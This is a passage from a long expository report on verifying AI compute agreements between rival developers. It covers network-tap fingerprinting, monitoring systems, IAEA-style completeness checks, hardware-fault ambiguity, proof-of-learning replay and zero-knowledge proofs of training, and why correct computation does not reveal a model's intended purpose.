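Instead of measuring the chips, a verifier could watch the cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that fingerprints everything entering or leaving a data centre. It works roughly as follows:

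1. All connections between the chips and the outside world go through the device.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, and sends the packets on at fixed times so that their timing can't carry one either.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Alder keeps the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. Alder has to enter the matching data into a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work explains them.

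If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however big the data centre is.

In step 2, the device often has to fill in random values that neither side may choose. Each side therefore commits to a number, and the device combines the two numbers after both sides have revealed them. Cleve's theorem about unfair coin tosses probably matters little here, because the other side would notice if a party stopped halfway to avoid an unwelcome number.

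Neither side has to trust a processor that belongs to the other. A fibre-optic splitter copies the light signal on its way to the verifier, so Alder can recompute every hash and check that nothing else leaves. But the verifier has to trust that the device is the only way data can leave the building. Someone has to guard the building and look for other channels, such as radio or power-line signals, and the proposal leaves that to others.

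The taps are meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving the building unnoticed. They don't count chip-hours, and they wouldn't directly prevent the run. They might still miss a leak, because a model's answers can vary slightly for technical reasons, and a developer could hide information in the variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips all answering users' questions, a one-terabyte model could leak out in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would largely solve this.

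The device doesn't exist yet. Its designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and they want specialists to try to break it.

### A complete monitoring system

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a larger system around these taps. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The system should fit existing data centres and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

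The random checks would take place in three small computer clusters inside Alder's data centre. Alder trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three clusters receive the same data, re-run the declared work and compare their results, and nothing leaves unless the results match.

The system can also include memory tests. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then demands randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice, so that the machine has no room for a hidden model. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a verifier can use such a test to tell whether an answer came from a server's own memory or its neighbour's.

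In this system, both sides would rely on cameras, sensors, inspections and perhaps guards of mixed backgrounds. It doesn't depend on a chip that both sides trust, because Cankaya doesn't expect rival states to be able to build one. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to make electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Cankaya also argues that knowing only a model's total training FLOP, or the share of computing that goes into training, is not enough to uncover secret AI development. This is a direct objection to the 40% calculation. The rules Cankaya considers include allowing only approved models to run and banning certain uses, and no total could verify compliance with those. If the agreement only caps training, a total is the right thing to compute, but the developers still need evidence about individual jobs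 to know that the total is true.

Much of this system has not been built. Engineers would still have to build a hard-wired version of the packet-cleaning device, develop reliable memory probes, and find a cheap way to stop signals from leaking through power cables. Cankaya also leaves open how rivals could safely install and power the equipment.

### Correct and complete declarations

All of these devices monitor only chips that the verifier already knows about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has long had the same problem. It distinguishes between correct declarations, which contain nothing false, and complete ones, which leave nothing out. Baker and colleagues used this distinction as the starting point for their four subgoals.

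The IAEA's mandate covers both correctness and completeness. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities (IAEA, 2022). IAEA (2013) therefore describes checking both as the agency's right and obligation. The need to check for completeness became obvious in 1991, when inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq. In 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should cover completeness too, according to a timeline from the U.S. Department of Energy (2021).

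An inspector can find errors in a declaration by comparing it with what is on site, but this comparison can't show what a state has left out. According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, the agency can be assured that a declaration is complete only if it is able to detect undeclared material and activities. The article contrasts South Africa, which cooperated through a long and difficult process that ended successfully, with North Korea, which cooperated at first but less and less once problems appeared. North Korea's declarations didn't match the inspectors' data, and the agency could not tell whether its initial report was complete.

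Even after decades of nuclear inspections, it is still hard to establish that a state has declared all its material. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more locations. For 75 of them, the IAEA drew the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. According to an EU statement (2026), the broader conclusion again covered 75 states, and the evaluation was still under way for 63.

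Without access, an inspector can't even confirm that a declaration is correct. In March 2026, the IAEA's head reported that inspectors had not had access to Iran's previously declared enriched uranium for more than eight months, so the agency could give no assurance that Iran had not diverted declared material (IAEA, 2026). An AI agreement would need a rule for what happens if a developer stops letting inspectors read its meters.

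The agreement would also have to say how much unexplained computing is too much. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded" (IAEA 2015). A similar threshold is harder to set for computing, because better algorithms steadily reduce the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability. Five million unexplained chip-hours might be harmless this year and worrying in three years, especially if chips are faster by then. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computing can work indefinitely.

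### Hidden clusters and duplicated work

Suppose the meters work perfectly and Alder honestly reports that its 100,000 known chips spent 35% of their time on training. But Alder also has 25,000 chips in a secret building that run only training, adding 18 million chip-hours a month. The protocol still computes a joint share of 35%, while the true share is 41.1%. Requiring signed meter readings doesn't help, because the secret building has no meter.

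To find such a building, the verifier has to rely mostly on people. Baker and colleagues point out that builders, maintenance staff, security guards, chip suppliers and accountants might all know about it. The researchers suggest that developers regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls. If all visits are the same length, the employer can't tell who reported something. But it isn't clear whether this would work against a developer that picks loyal staff and tells each of them very little.

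The developers could also agree to limit how many chips each of them owns, whatever it uses them for. The verifier would then only have to look for undeclared chips, and would not need the 40% calculation or any information about workloads. But the limit would restrict harmless uses as much as dangerous ones.

A developer can also hide secret training at a known site by overstating how much computing its permitted work took, for instance by counting the same job twice. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers search for near-identical jobs and inspect code for calculations whose results are never used, though they consider the second check harder. Repeated calculations are weak evidence of cheating because legitimate training also repeats many of them, since recomputing an intermediate result is often faster than fetching it from memory.

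Two developers might also count the same chips by accident. If Birch rents 10,000 chips to Cedar, both may include them in their totals. To catch this, the developers could enter signed lists of chip serial numbers into the joint protocol, which could find duplicates without revealing the rest of anybody's list. No published proposal seems to suggest this, but it would take very little computation compared with training a model.

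### Is it a fault or is it cheating?

When a protocol detects a wrong message signed by Birch, the others know it came from Birch's machines. A failed hardware check is more ambiguous. Cankaya notes that a hash mismatch may result from cheating, a cosmic ray flipping a bit, or an error in the checking software.

Hardware in large clusters also fails often. Using figures from Meta, Cankaya and colleagues assume one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or about 96 failures a day for 200,000 chips. Alder, Birch and Cedar have 240,000 chips in total, so they could expect about 115 a day.

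Faults can make random checks much less useful. Suppose 0.1% of Alder's records are false and a verifier checks 3,000 records at random. If honest records never fail the check, the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. But if faults make 0.1% of honest records fail too, an honest developer will have three failures on average and a cheater about six. If the agreement requires an investigation after seven failures, an honest developer will trigger one 3% of the time and a cheater only 39% of the time.

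This greatly changes the penalty needed to deter cheating. If undetected cheating is worth $1 billion and a cheater keeps nothing when caught, the penalty has to be more than about $50 million when the chance of detection is 95%, and more than $1.5 billion when it is 39%.

More checks help. If the verifier ran 30,000 and investigated after 45 failures, it would catch the cheater about 98% of the time and investigate an honest developer less than 1% of the time. These figures assume that faults are independent and that the verifier knows how often they occur. Cankaya therefore wants extensive testing before anyone relies on the system, so that both sides know what normal faults look like.

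Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers respond to ambiguous findings in stages. They would first ask for an explanation, then check the suspicious site more intensively, and then request access they wouldn't normally have. In extreme cases, they could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. A partial penalty could deter developers from combining many ambiguous violations into a large one.

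How much ambiguity to accept is partly a political decision. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

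### Would a jointly staffed data centre be simpler?

If the developers need guards and inspectors anyway, they might not need much cryptography. They could put their chips in a data centre on neutral ground and have technicians from each developer set up every machine together. Everyone would know what the machines ran and for how many chip-hours, so there would be no private figures to add up.

This is probably the better solution for a small number of chips and a model that isn't secret, but it is much harder to use for developers' normal work. Technicians who can see exactly what a machine is running may also be able to copy a rival's model or learn how the rival trains it. Daley argues that any measure that gives one side more assurance may also expose the other side's secrets. Alder, Birch and Cedar would also have to move 240,000 chips, or let their rivals' staff into every building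 that holds them.

Cryptography can reduce how much access rivals need. In Cankaya's system, the verifier's staff guard the data centre and inspect the monitoring equipment but never see the data. Devices that the verifier relies on do process Alder's secrets in at least two places. The taps only hash the data, while the facility for random checks has to run complex programs on it. That facility could be as small as three server racks, which would be much easier to guard very strictly than a whole data centre. Neither arrangement would reveal a hidden cluster somewhere else.

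Once inspectors or meters have established each developer's figures, using MPC to calculate the total only adds confidentiality. How much that helps depends on how secret the figures need to be. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns which data centres much less sensitive than information about what runs on them, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Developers may still want to keep their training hours private, and the protocol takes little enough computation to be practical for that. If they are willing to publish their hours, they can calculate the total without MPC.

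## Can a developer prove that a training run happened as declared?

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes a method for finding undeclared computing. The method has to assume that the declared work ran, because a power meter can't confirm it. To confirm it, Birch needs evidence about the computation itself. It could have parts of Alder's training re-run or ask Alder for a zero-knowledge proof.

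### Malicious security with one secret input

A zero-knowledge proof is a special case of malicious security in which only one party has a secret input. In the ideal run, Alder gives a trusted party a public statement, such as "this model came from the data and code I committed to", together with the secret data, code and intermediate results that show the statement is true. The trusted party checks them and tells Birch "yes" or "no". A real proof has to match this whichever side cheats, so Alder can't make a false statement pass, except with a tiny probability, and Birch can't learn anything beyond the answer.

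This avoids two of the problems with joint training. Alder can train on its own chips with unencrypted data and produce the proof separately, while in SPDZ every multiplication has to go through the protocol. Cleve's theorem about unfair coin tosses doesn't matter here, because only Birch receives an output. Alder gains nothing by stopping halfway, and Birch can treat a missing proof as a failed one.

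But Alder still chooses its secret input. A proof that the model came from *some* training data would be of little use, because Alder might be able to make up suitable data afterwards. The statement being proved has to refer to data that Alder fixed before it knew the result of the training.

### Replaying parts of a run

The first proposals used replay instead of cryptographic proofs. In 2021, Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning to help settle disputes about who owns a model. The trainer saves a snapshot of the weights every *k* steps and records which data it used in which order. A verifier picks a few pairs of consecutive snapshots, repeats the *k* steps between them, and checks that the result is close to the second snapshot. Someone who stole only the finished weights would find it hard to produce such a history.

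*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted this idea to rules on large training runs. Each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to supply a matching training history for each hash they found. To keep the history secret, both sides would replay parts of it on a small offline cluster that they both trust. Shavit calculated that inspecting about 60 of a developer's 100,000 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days.

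Alder is a more difficult opponent than a thief because it knows the true history and may be willing to use more computing to fake one than it used for the original run. For example, it could claim that the weights on a chip were random starting values and that training hadn't begun. It could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended.

Shavit would stop both tricks by requiring all starting weights to come from a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that a verifier can recompute them. Developers could also commit to their data and settings before training. Alder wouldn't yet know which weights the run will produce, so it couldn't prepare a false history that leads to them. Committing to the data in advance is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model generates some of its own training data.

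Other researchers had already fooled the original version of proof-of-learning. Shavit left it to future work to find an efficient method that is provably hard to fool.

### How many steps does a verifier have to check?

Suppose a fraction *f* of the steps in Alder's declared history is false, and the verifier checks *n* steps at random. Each check misses the false steps with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one is

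1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The length of the run doesn't affect the result, as with the random checks of network records, which makes sampling attractive for frontier training.

However, the result depends heavily on how much Alder has to falsify. For a run with 100,000 steps:

| False steps | Share of the run | Chance that 300 checks find one |
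|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.3% |

Hiding a large amount of computing usually means falsifying many steps, so sampling should catch it. Sampling could more easily miss poisoned data. In the earlier example of 4 trillion tokens and 250,000 steps, each step uses 16 million tokens, enough for several thousand documents. Alder could fit a set of undeclared documents into a single step, although the model might not learn much from seeing them once.

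In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for customers who pay a cloud company to train a model. They divide the training into blocks of a few layers and a few steps each. If the company tampers with 100 out of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten, the customer has about a 65% chance of detecting it. A clever attacker would therefore tamper with as few blocks as possible. The company must not learn which blocks the customer will check until it has committed to all of them.

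Sampling gives covert security, not malicious security. If cheating would gain someone $1 billion, as in the earlier calculations, a penalty of a little over $50 million is again enough to deter them if they have to falsify 1% of the steps. If they need only one false step, the penalty would have to be more than $300 billion.

### Getting the same rounding errors twice

Replay only works if an honest developer's results are repeatable. AI chips make this difficult because they round after almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A chip splits long sums into parts that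 it computes simultaneously, and different chips and programs split them differently, so they can get different results from the same numbers.

If the verifier can't reproduce the rounding, it has to accept results that are only approximately right, and Alder may be able to hide something within the allowed error. Cankaya found in June 2026 that the rounding can usually be reproduced when chips run a finished model. With the same type of chip, the same software and the same number of requests processed together, the results were identical to the last bit, except in a few programs where the chip adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. The only extra information the developer would have to record is the number of requests in each pass through the model.

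Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, including for a full pass through a language model with 4 billion parameters. A verifier could therefore check results without owning the same chips as Alder. Reproducing the rounding exactly can also reveal cheating, because secretly adding a request to a batch often changes how the results of the other requests are rounded. But these tests covered running models, not training them. Training also works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight, and usually combines the adjustments from many chips.

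Other researchers accept small differences and try to make the tolerance hard to exploit. Jin and colleagues re-run sampled blocks in a TEE and compare the results with the recorded ones. Recording added 11–28% to the training time of a 14-billion-parameter model. When they applied the method to running models in bfloat16, a number format common in AI, the errors in honest runs were large enough to hide an attacker's changes. With a more precise format, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

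*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead of weights. It first measures how much honestly computed gradients differ between types of chip, then rejects any gradient outside that range. One attacker in the tests knew the limits and kept every change within them. This attacker defeated each of three earlier methods in at least one setting, but under *OVIG* never changed the model's behaviour as intended. Checking added a 14.3% computing overhead.

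*OVIG* aims to detect only deviations that show up in the gradients. When the researchers reused the limits on other datasets and chips, honest training failed the check 0.055% of the time on average. If that rate applied independently to each of 300 checks, an honest developer would have a 15% chance of failing at least one. *OVIG* also doesn't keep the data private during a dispute, and it relies on a committee with an honest majority. It is intended for customers of cloud companies and would suit rival developers much less well.

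### Can sampling make slow proofs affordable?

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a cluster that both sides trust with Alder's secrets, but the main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how Garg and colleagues formulated zero-knowledge proofs of training, and how later work such as Kaizen made it easier to combine proofs of many steps. According to the survey, training is much harder to prove than inference because it takes so long and each step depends on the one before.

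In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report that the fastest system they found takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Another needs about 250 seconds to prove one step of a less compute-intensive form of training, which changes only a small add-on to a model of that size. They also cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. At that rate, 10,000 chips that finished a run in 29 days would need about 40,000 years to prove it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, also consider full proofs of training impractical because they take too much computing, and prove properties of the finished model instead.

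In 2026, people working on AI verification debated whether this overhead matters if the developer only has to prove a random sample. If proofs are a million times slower than running the model, and the developer uses 0.1% of its computing on them, it can prove one token in a billion. A cheater could then falsify around a billion tokens before it was likely to be caught, which may be acceptable because that is only a few gigabytes of text.

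*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that recent systems can prove a whole generated sequence at once, without proving the growing context again for each new token. Developers could then sample whole answers instead of single tokens. A common objection to proving single tokens is that each one depends on everything before it. Proving one token at the end of a 10,000-token conversation may require proving the processing of all 10,000, which would take thousands of times more computation.

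Researchers still disagree about how close this is to practical use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) still rated such proofs as needing research and development, and found that none of the four companies it examined offered them.

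Sampling whole steps doesn't make proofs of training affordable. If a $100 million run has 100,000 steps, each step costs $1,000. With an overhead of 5 × 10^5, proving a single step would cost $500 million, five times as much as the entire run. A developer could not afford to prove 300 steps. To be practical, a proof must also sample the arithmetic within each step.

### A design for proving frontier training

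Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published such a design in June 2026. It requires the training to be repeatable to the last bit. An auditor, who could work for Birch or for an independent body, then checks Alder's run as follows:

1. Before training, Alder publishes a hash that fixes its dataset, its starting weights and a detailed specification of the training. The specification covers the model's architecture, the operations in each step, the order of additions and the random seed. All of this stays secret.
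2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. Alder runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the specification, which shows that the specification describes a program that Alder can really run.
3. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. Alder publishes the hashes in a chain in which each entry depends on the one before, so it can't change an old entry without changing everything after it.
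4. Network taps hash the messages between servers. Without them, Alder could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never happened on its cluster.
5. The auditor committed to a secret random number before training began. When the chain is complete, the auditor signs the last entry and reveals the number, which determines the steps, layers and individual values to check.
6. Alder loads the saved weights for each chosen step and repeats the step on its own chips. It gives the intermediate results to a public checking program, which compares them with the published hashes and the tapped messages, and recalculates the chosen values.
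7. Alder runs the checking program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that the program ran correctly and found no errors. Alder can combine many such proofs into one of about 200 kilobytes, and the auditor can verify it on a laptop in milliseconds.

Alder arranges the hashes as Merkle trees. It hashes each piece of data, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash is left, which it publishes. To prove later that a particular piece was among a billion others, Alder needs only 30 further hashes. The checking program can therefore confirm a single number without processing the whole dataset or model.

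Without the auditor's random number, Alder could limit its cheating to steps that nobody would check. The commitment also prevents the auditor from changing which steps are checked after seeing the chain, for example to avoid a step where an ally had cheated.

Most of the reduction in computation comes from step 6. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and the result of a single multiplication can have 2,048 × 16,384 = 33.6 million entries. The program recalculates only 4,605 of them, chosen at random. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof made this way takes about 82,000 times less computation than checking every entry.

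The new design is also meant to prove what the chips calculated, including the rounding. Earlier systems converted the model to whole-number arithmetic, which is much easier to prove, so they proved a slightly different computation from the one on the chips. The new design splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and checks the rounding with about 90 elementary constraints for each multiplication and addition.

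### Proving that a run stayed below a compute cap

Alder could add a public promise to its first commitment, for instance that the run will use no more than 10^25 FLOP. The proofs then carry a running total:

*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + operations in step *t*,

and the checking program rejects any step at which *F*(*t*) exceeds the limit. In the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters, each of the 250,000 steps takes 3.84 × 10^19 FLOP, so the total ends at 9.6 × 10^24. Alder could add about 10,000 steps without breaking its promise, but step 260,417 would take it over the limit.

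Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect such a cap to be much cheaper to verify than the full training procedure, because it leaves a cheater with fewer options:

- If the model has more parameters per layer than Alder declared, its weights don't fit the declared shape.
- If the model has more layers, the results at the end of the declared model don't match the rest of the training.
- If Alder runs more steps than it declared, the taps record too many messages.
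- If Alder trains on twice as much data as it committed to, half of the steps use data that aren't in the committed dataset. Seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one of these steps.

Checking a cap would cost an estimated $15,000–25,000. Proving 500 to 1,000 randomly chosen full steps, which other kinds of claim might require, would cost an estimated $7–14 million.

### What the design would cost, and what is missing

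For a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verification would add 2–10% to the cost of training. Most of this comes from making the training repeatable, for which they measured an overhead of 1.6% for short texts and 8.2% for longer ones when training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. They estimate that hashing adds another 0.5–1.5%, and that a mixture of low-compute and thorough proofs adds about 0.33%. Alder would also have to store 810 gigabytes of weights after every step. It could keep only the weights from the last 100 steps, but then the auditor would have to choose steps to check before Alder deleted them, or Alder would have to reconstruct them exactly from older snapshots.

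Nobody has built this system. The researchers measured only one part of the total, the overhead of repeatable training, and they used a model almost 60 times smaller than the one in their estimate. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate of about $14,000 to prove a full training step may also be too low. Their calculation uses a group of 2,048 tokens, but a training step for a model of this size usually processes millions. The auditor would probably have to pay for many more proofs or check only a random selection of the thousands of groups in each step, which could also miss cheating in the unchecked groups.

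The researchers list thirteen open problems and consider three of them critical. The first is making attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other, repeatable with an overhead below 5%. The overhead for its backward calculation is currently 23–82%. The second is matching the bytes that the taps capture to the numbers in the training program, which is difficult because the communication software doesn't arrange them in a fixed, documented way. The third and riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the complete backward calculation for a language model in the chips' own arithmetic, which nobody has done yet. The researchers aim to do this for a model with just one million parameters, and say they would have to redesign the protocol if it turned out to be impossible.

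The design also leaves out much of how companies train frontier models today. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning after the initial training, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The taps also can't capture traffic between chips in the same server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat these as later additions. Until somebody makes them, even a working system could verify only part of the training behind many leading models.

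Hardware faults would make some results ambiguous, as they do in random checks of a data centre's records. The researchers expect between 100 and 1,000 undetected calculation errors in a run of this size. A single flipped bit can change everything that follows in the same step, which can leave an honest developer unable to reproduce its own published hashes.

The estimated overhead of 2–10% is for recording a run and proving a small sample of it, while the far higher earlier figure of 5 × 10^5 is for proving the whole run. Each proof could offer nearly perfect protection against a false statement, but the guarantee for the run as a whole is weaker. If 1% of the steps are bad and the auditor checks 1,000, the chance of missing all the bad ones is about 1 in 23,000. But if a run of 100,000 steps has a single bad one, the same audit would miss it 99% of the time.

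The design therefore looks more promising for compute caps than for proving that nobody tampered with a model. Alder can't hide much extra computing in a single step, but it might be able to tamper with the model in that step.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a complete proof wouldn't show that the declared history is the only possible one. Suppose a model predicts *y* from *x* using *y* = *wx*, and every training step uses all the data. At each step, the training program adjusts *w* in proportion to Σ*x*(*wx* − *y*). This sum is 100*w* − 200 for 100 records in which *x* = 1 and *y* = 2, and also for 25 records in which *x* = 2 and *y* = 4. Both datasets therefore give the same weight after every step, so Alder could train on one dataset, declare the other, and produce a valid proof.

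In this example both histories produce the same model, so the difference matters only if the rules restrict which data a developer may use. Two such histories are presumably far harder to find for a large neural network, especially if Alder has to commit to its data in advance and hash intermediate results during the run. But a proof still shows only that the declared data lead to these weights. Other evidence, such as the network taps, is needed to connect that computation to what the chips did.

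The starting weights are probably a bigger loophole. Alder could train a model in secret for months, then declare the result as the starting point of a new, modest run. The first proof in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design shows that training began with the committed weights, but not where those weights came from. Shavit's rule that starting weights must come from a short seed would address this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention a similar check as a future upgrade but haven't worked out all the details.

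Alder may also have carried out other runs on undeclared chips. Such a run could produce a second model, and it could also contribute to the declared one. For example, Alder could use a secret, more powerful model to write some of the training data. The proof would correctly count the operations in the declared run but omit those used to train the secret model and generate the data.

Finally, the checking program itself may contain mistakes. In the earlier proof that Alder's figure was below 512, Alder wrote the figure as nine binary digits and proved that each was a 0 or a 1. If the programmer forgot to include that check, Alder could enter a 2 in the 256s place and use the other digits to add 88. The program would accept this as proof that the figure was below 512, although it was 600. Tests that used only true statements would never reveal the mistake, because those statements would still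 pass.

A program that checks a whole training step is far more complicated, and different types of chip need different rules for rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the program to be public, so that every developer can have its own experts examine it before relying on it. But a developer that found a mistake of this kind might keep it secret and exploit it.

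## Why does a correct computation not show what the model is for?

Suppose the checking program contains no mistakes, Alder trained its model exactly as declared, and Birch holds a valid proof. Birch may still worry about what Alder will do with the model. It helps to separate three claims:

- **The run:** this program, these data and this much computing produced these weights.
- **The model:** the weights have a certain property, for instance that the model can't write working malware.
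- **The plan:** Alder will use the model for a certain purpose, such as helping software companies repair their products.

Malicious security covers the training run, whether the developers train together or Alder proves its own training to Birch. Tests can partly settle claims about the model. But what the developers plan to use the model for isn't a fact about the computation, and Baker and colleagues don't mention it in any of their four subgoals. They also warn that a rule can fail to achieve its aim even when everyone follows it. A verifier may be certain that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, but somebody still has to work out whether that makes the model less dangerous.

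Requiring each developer to state its purpose in the protocol's input would not prove what the model is for, because Birch would write its own statement and could lie in it as easily as in any other input.

### Identical records, different plans

Let *R* be everything a verifier could collect about a training run, including the inputs, messages, random numbers, outputs and proofs. Alder has either plan A, which the rules allow, or plan B, which they forbid. Suppose *R* has the same probability distribution under both plans. Then for any test *T* that reads *R* and answers "A" or "B",

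Pr[*T*(*R*) = "B" | plan B] = Pr[*T*(*R*) = "B" | plan A].

The left side is the chance that the test flags a developer with the forbidden plan, and the right side is the chance that it flags an innocent one. Because the two are equal, a test that flags 95% of offenders also flags 95% of innocent developers. More computing power or a better test won't change this, because the equation holds for every *T*.

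If the two distributions differ slightly, let *δ* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two plans give to any set of records. The chance of catching an offender can then exceed the chance of accusing an innocent developer by at most *δ*. This argument uses the same reasoning as the definition of malicious security, which also rests on two distributions that no test can distinguish. Published work on AI verification doesn't seem to state the argument in this form.

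For example, Alder trains a model that reads software and finds security flaws. Under plan A, it sells the model to software companies, which repair the flaws. Under plan B, it gives the model to an intelligence agency, which uses the flaws to break into foreign networks. Both customers want a model that finds as many real flaws as possible, so Alder picks the same data, architecture and reward for each confirmed flaw. It may also train the model to show that a flaw can be exploited, since defenders need to know which flaws are real. If the training is bit-for-bit reproducible and Alder uses the same random seed, both plans produce the same weights, hashes and proof.

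Alder may not have a plan for the model yet, or it may change its plan later. Two years after an honest run, it could have new owners or receive an order from its government. The records of the run don't change when the plan does, so no calculation on them could reveal the new plan. If somebody steals the weights, the thief's plans matter more than Alder's.

### What the program, the data and the reward reveal

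The argument applies only when different plans produce the same records, and different plans often produce different ones. In joint training, the developers agree on the program and the objective in advance, which rules out every purpose the finished model can't serve. If Alder and Birch jointly train a small model that predicts tomorrow's weather maps from today's, Birch can't use it to write malware. Birch could still use the forecasts to plan air raids, so agreeing on the objective doesn't rule out every harmful purpose.

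Agreeing on the training objective rules out more purposes when the model is narrow. A large language model spends most of its training learning to predict the next token, which is useful preparation for almost any purpose. By contrast, the very small models that developers could realistically train with full malicious security tend to have few uses. Agreement on the objective is therefore most informative for the models that worry rivals least. Birch may also pursue a hidden objective by poisoning its own data.

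Training data can be better evidence of purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could restrict frontier models specialised for military use by limiting the data that developers train them on, such as weapons data. They add that narrow military applications may often need only small-scale AI, which their framework doesn't cover.

To see how strong such evidence might be, suppose that 10% of developers who train flaw-finding models plan to attack someone. Of these, 40% train on detailed maps of a particular foreign network, compared with 2% of the others. If inspectors find such maps in Alder's data, the probability that Alder plans an attack rises from 10% to

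(0.1 × 0.4)/(0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 69%.

This would justify an investigation. Finding no maps is much weaker evidence, since it only lowers the probability from 10% to 6.4%. Once developers know what the inspectors are looking for, the attackers will leave the maps out. That may make their model worse at attacking that network, so the inspection is still of some use, but inspectors can no longer identify the attackers from the data.

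A reward function is the program that scores a model's attempts in reinforcement learning. It is often better evidence of the developer's purpose than the data, because it defines what the developer wants the model to improve at. A reward for avoiding detection by a network's security staff is more suspicious than a reward for finding flaws. But companies also hire people to imitate attackers to test their defences, and a model doing this work would need the same skill, so the reward doesn't show whom the model will be used against.

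### Later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller amount of data, usually to specialise it. It takes very little computing. For the model with 400 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, fine-tuning on another 100 million tokens takes

6 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP,

which is one 40,000th of the original run. At 40% utilisation, 100 H100s could do it in under two hours. A developer with 5 million unexplained chip-hours, as in the earlier examples, could do it 30,000 times.

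Alder could therefore pass every inspection of its main run, then add the revealing data or switch to another reward function. In joint training, any developer that receives the weights can do the same on its own. Either change is far below the scale that Baker and colleagues try to verify. They see an advantage in that limit because it keeps governments out of smaller activities, but they admit that a frontier model might be dangerous even without large-scale use.

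Fine-tuning also limits what tests of the model can show, since the results apply only to the weights that the testers had. If Alder changes the weights the next day, the results don't cover the new model. Training records can help explain a bad test result. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a model is easy to misuse, and a verifier may want to know whether somebody removed its safeguards by fine-tuning or the safeguards never worked well. To find out, the verifier needs records of the fine-tuning, which might have taken place on a few chips that nobody monitored.

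A small amount of fine-tuning works best when the model already has most of the necessary abilities. Nobody could make the weather model good at finding flaws with 100 million tokens, so the agreed program still excludes some purposes, though far fewer for a general-purpose model.

### Rice's theorem and its limits

If Birch can't verify Alder's plan, it might settle for verifying that the model can't do certain things. Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because a question nobody asked might have revealed it.

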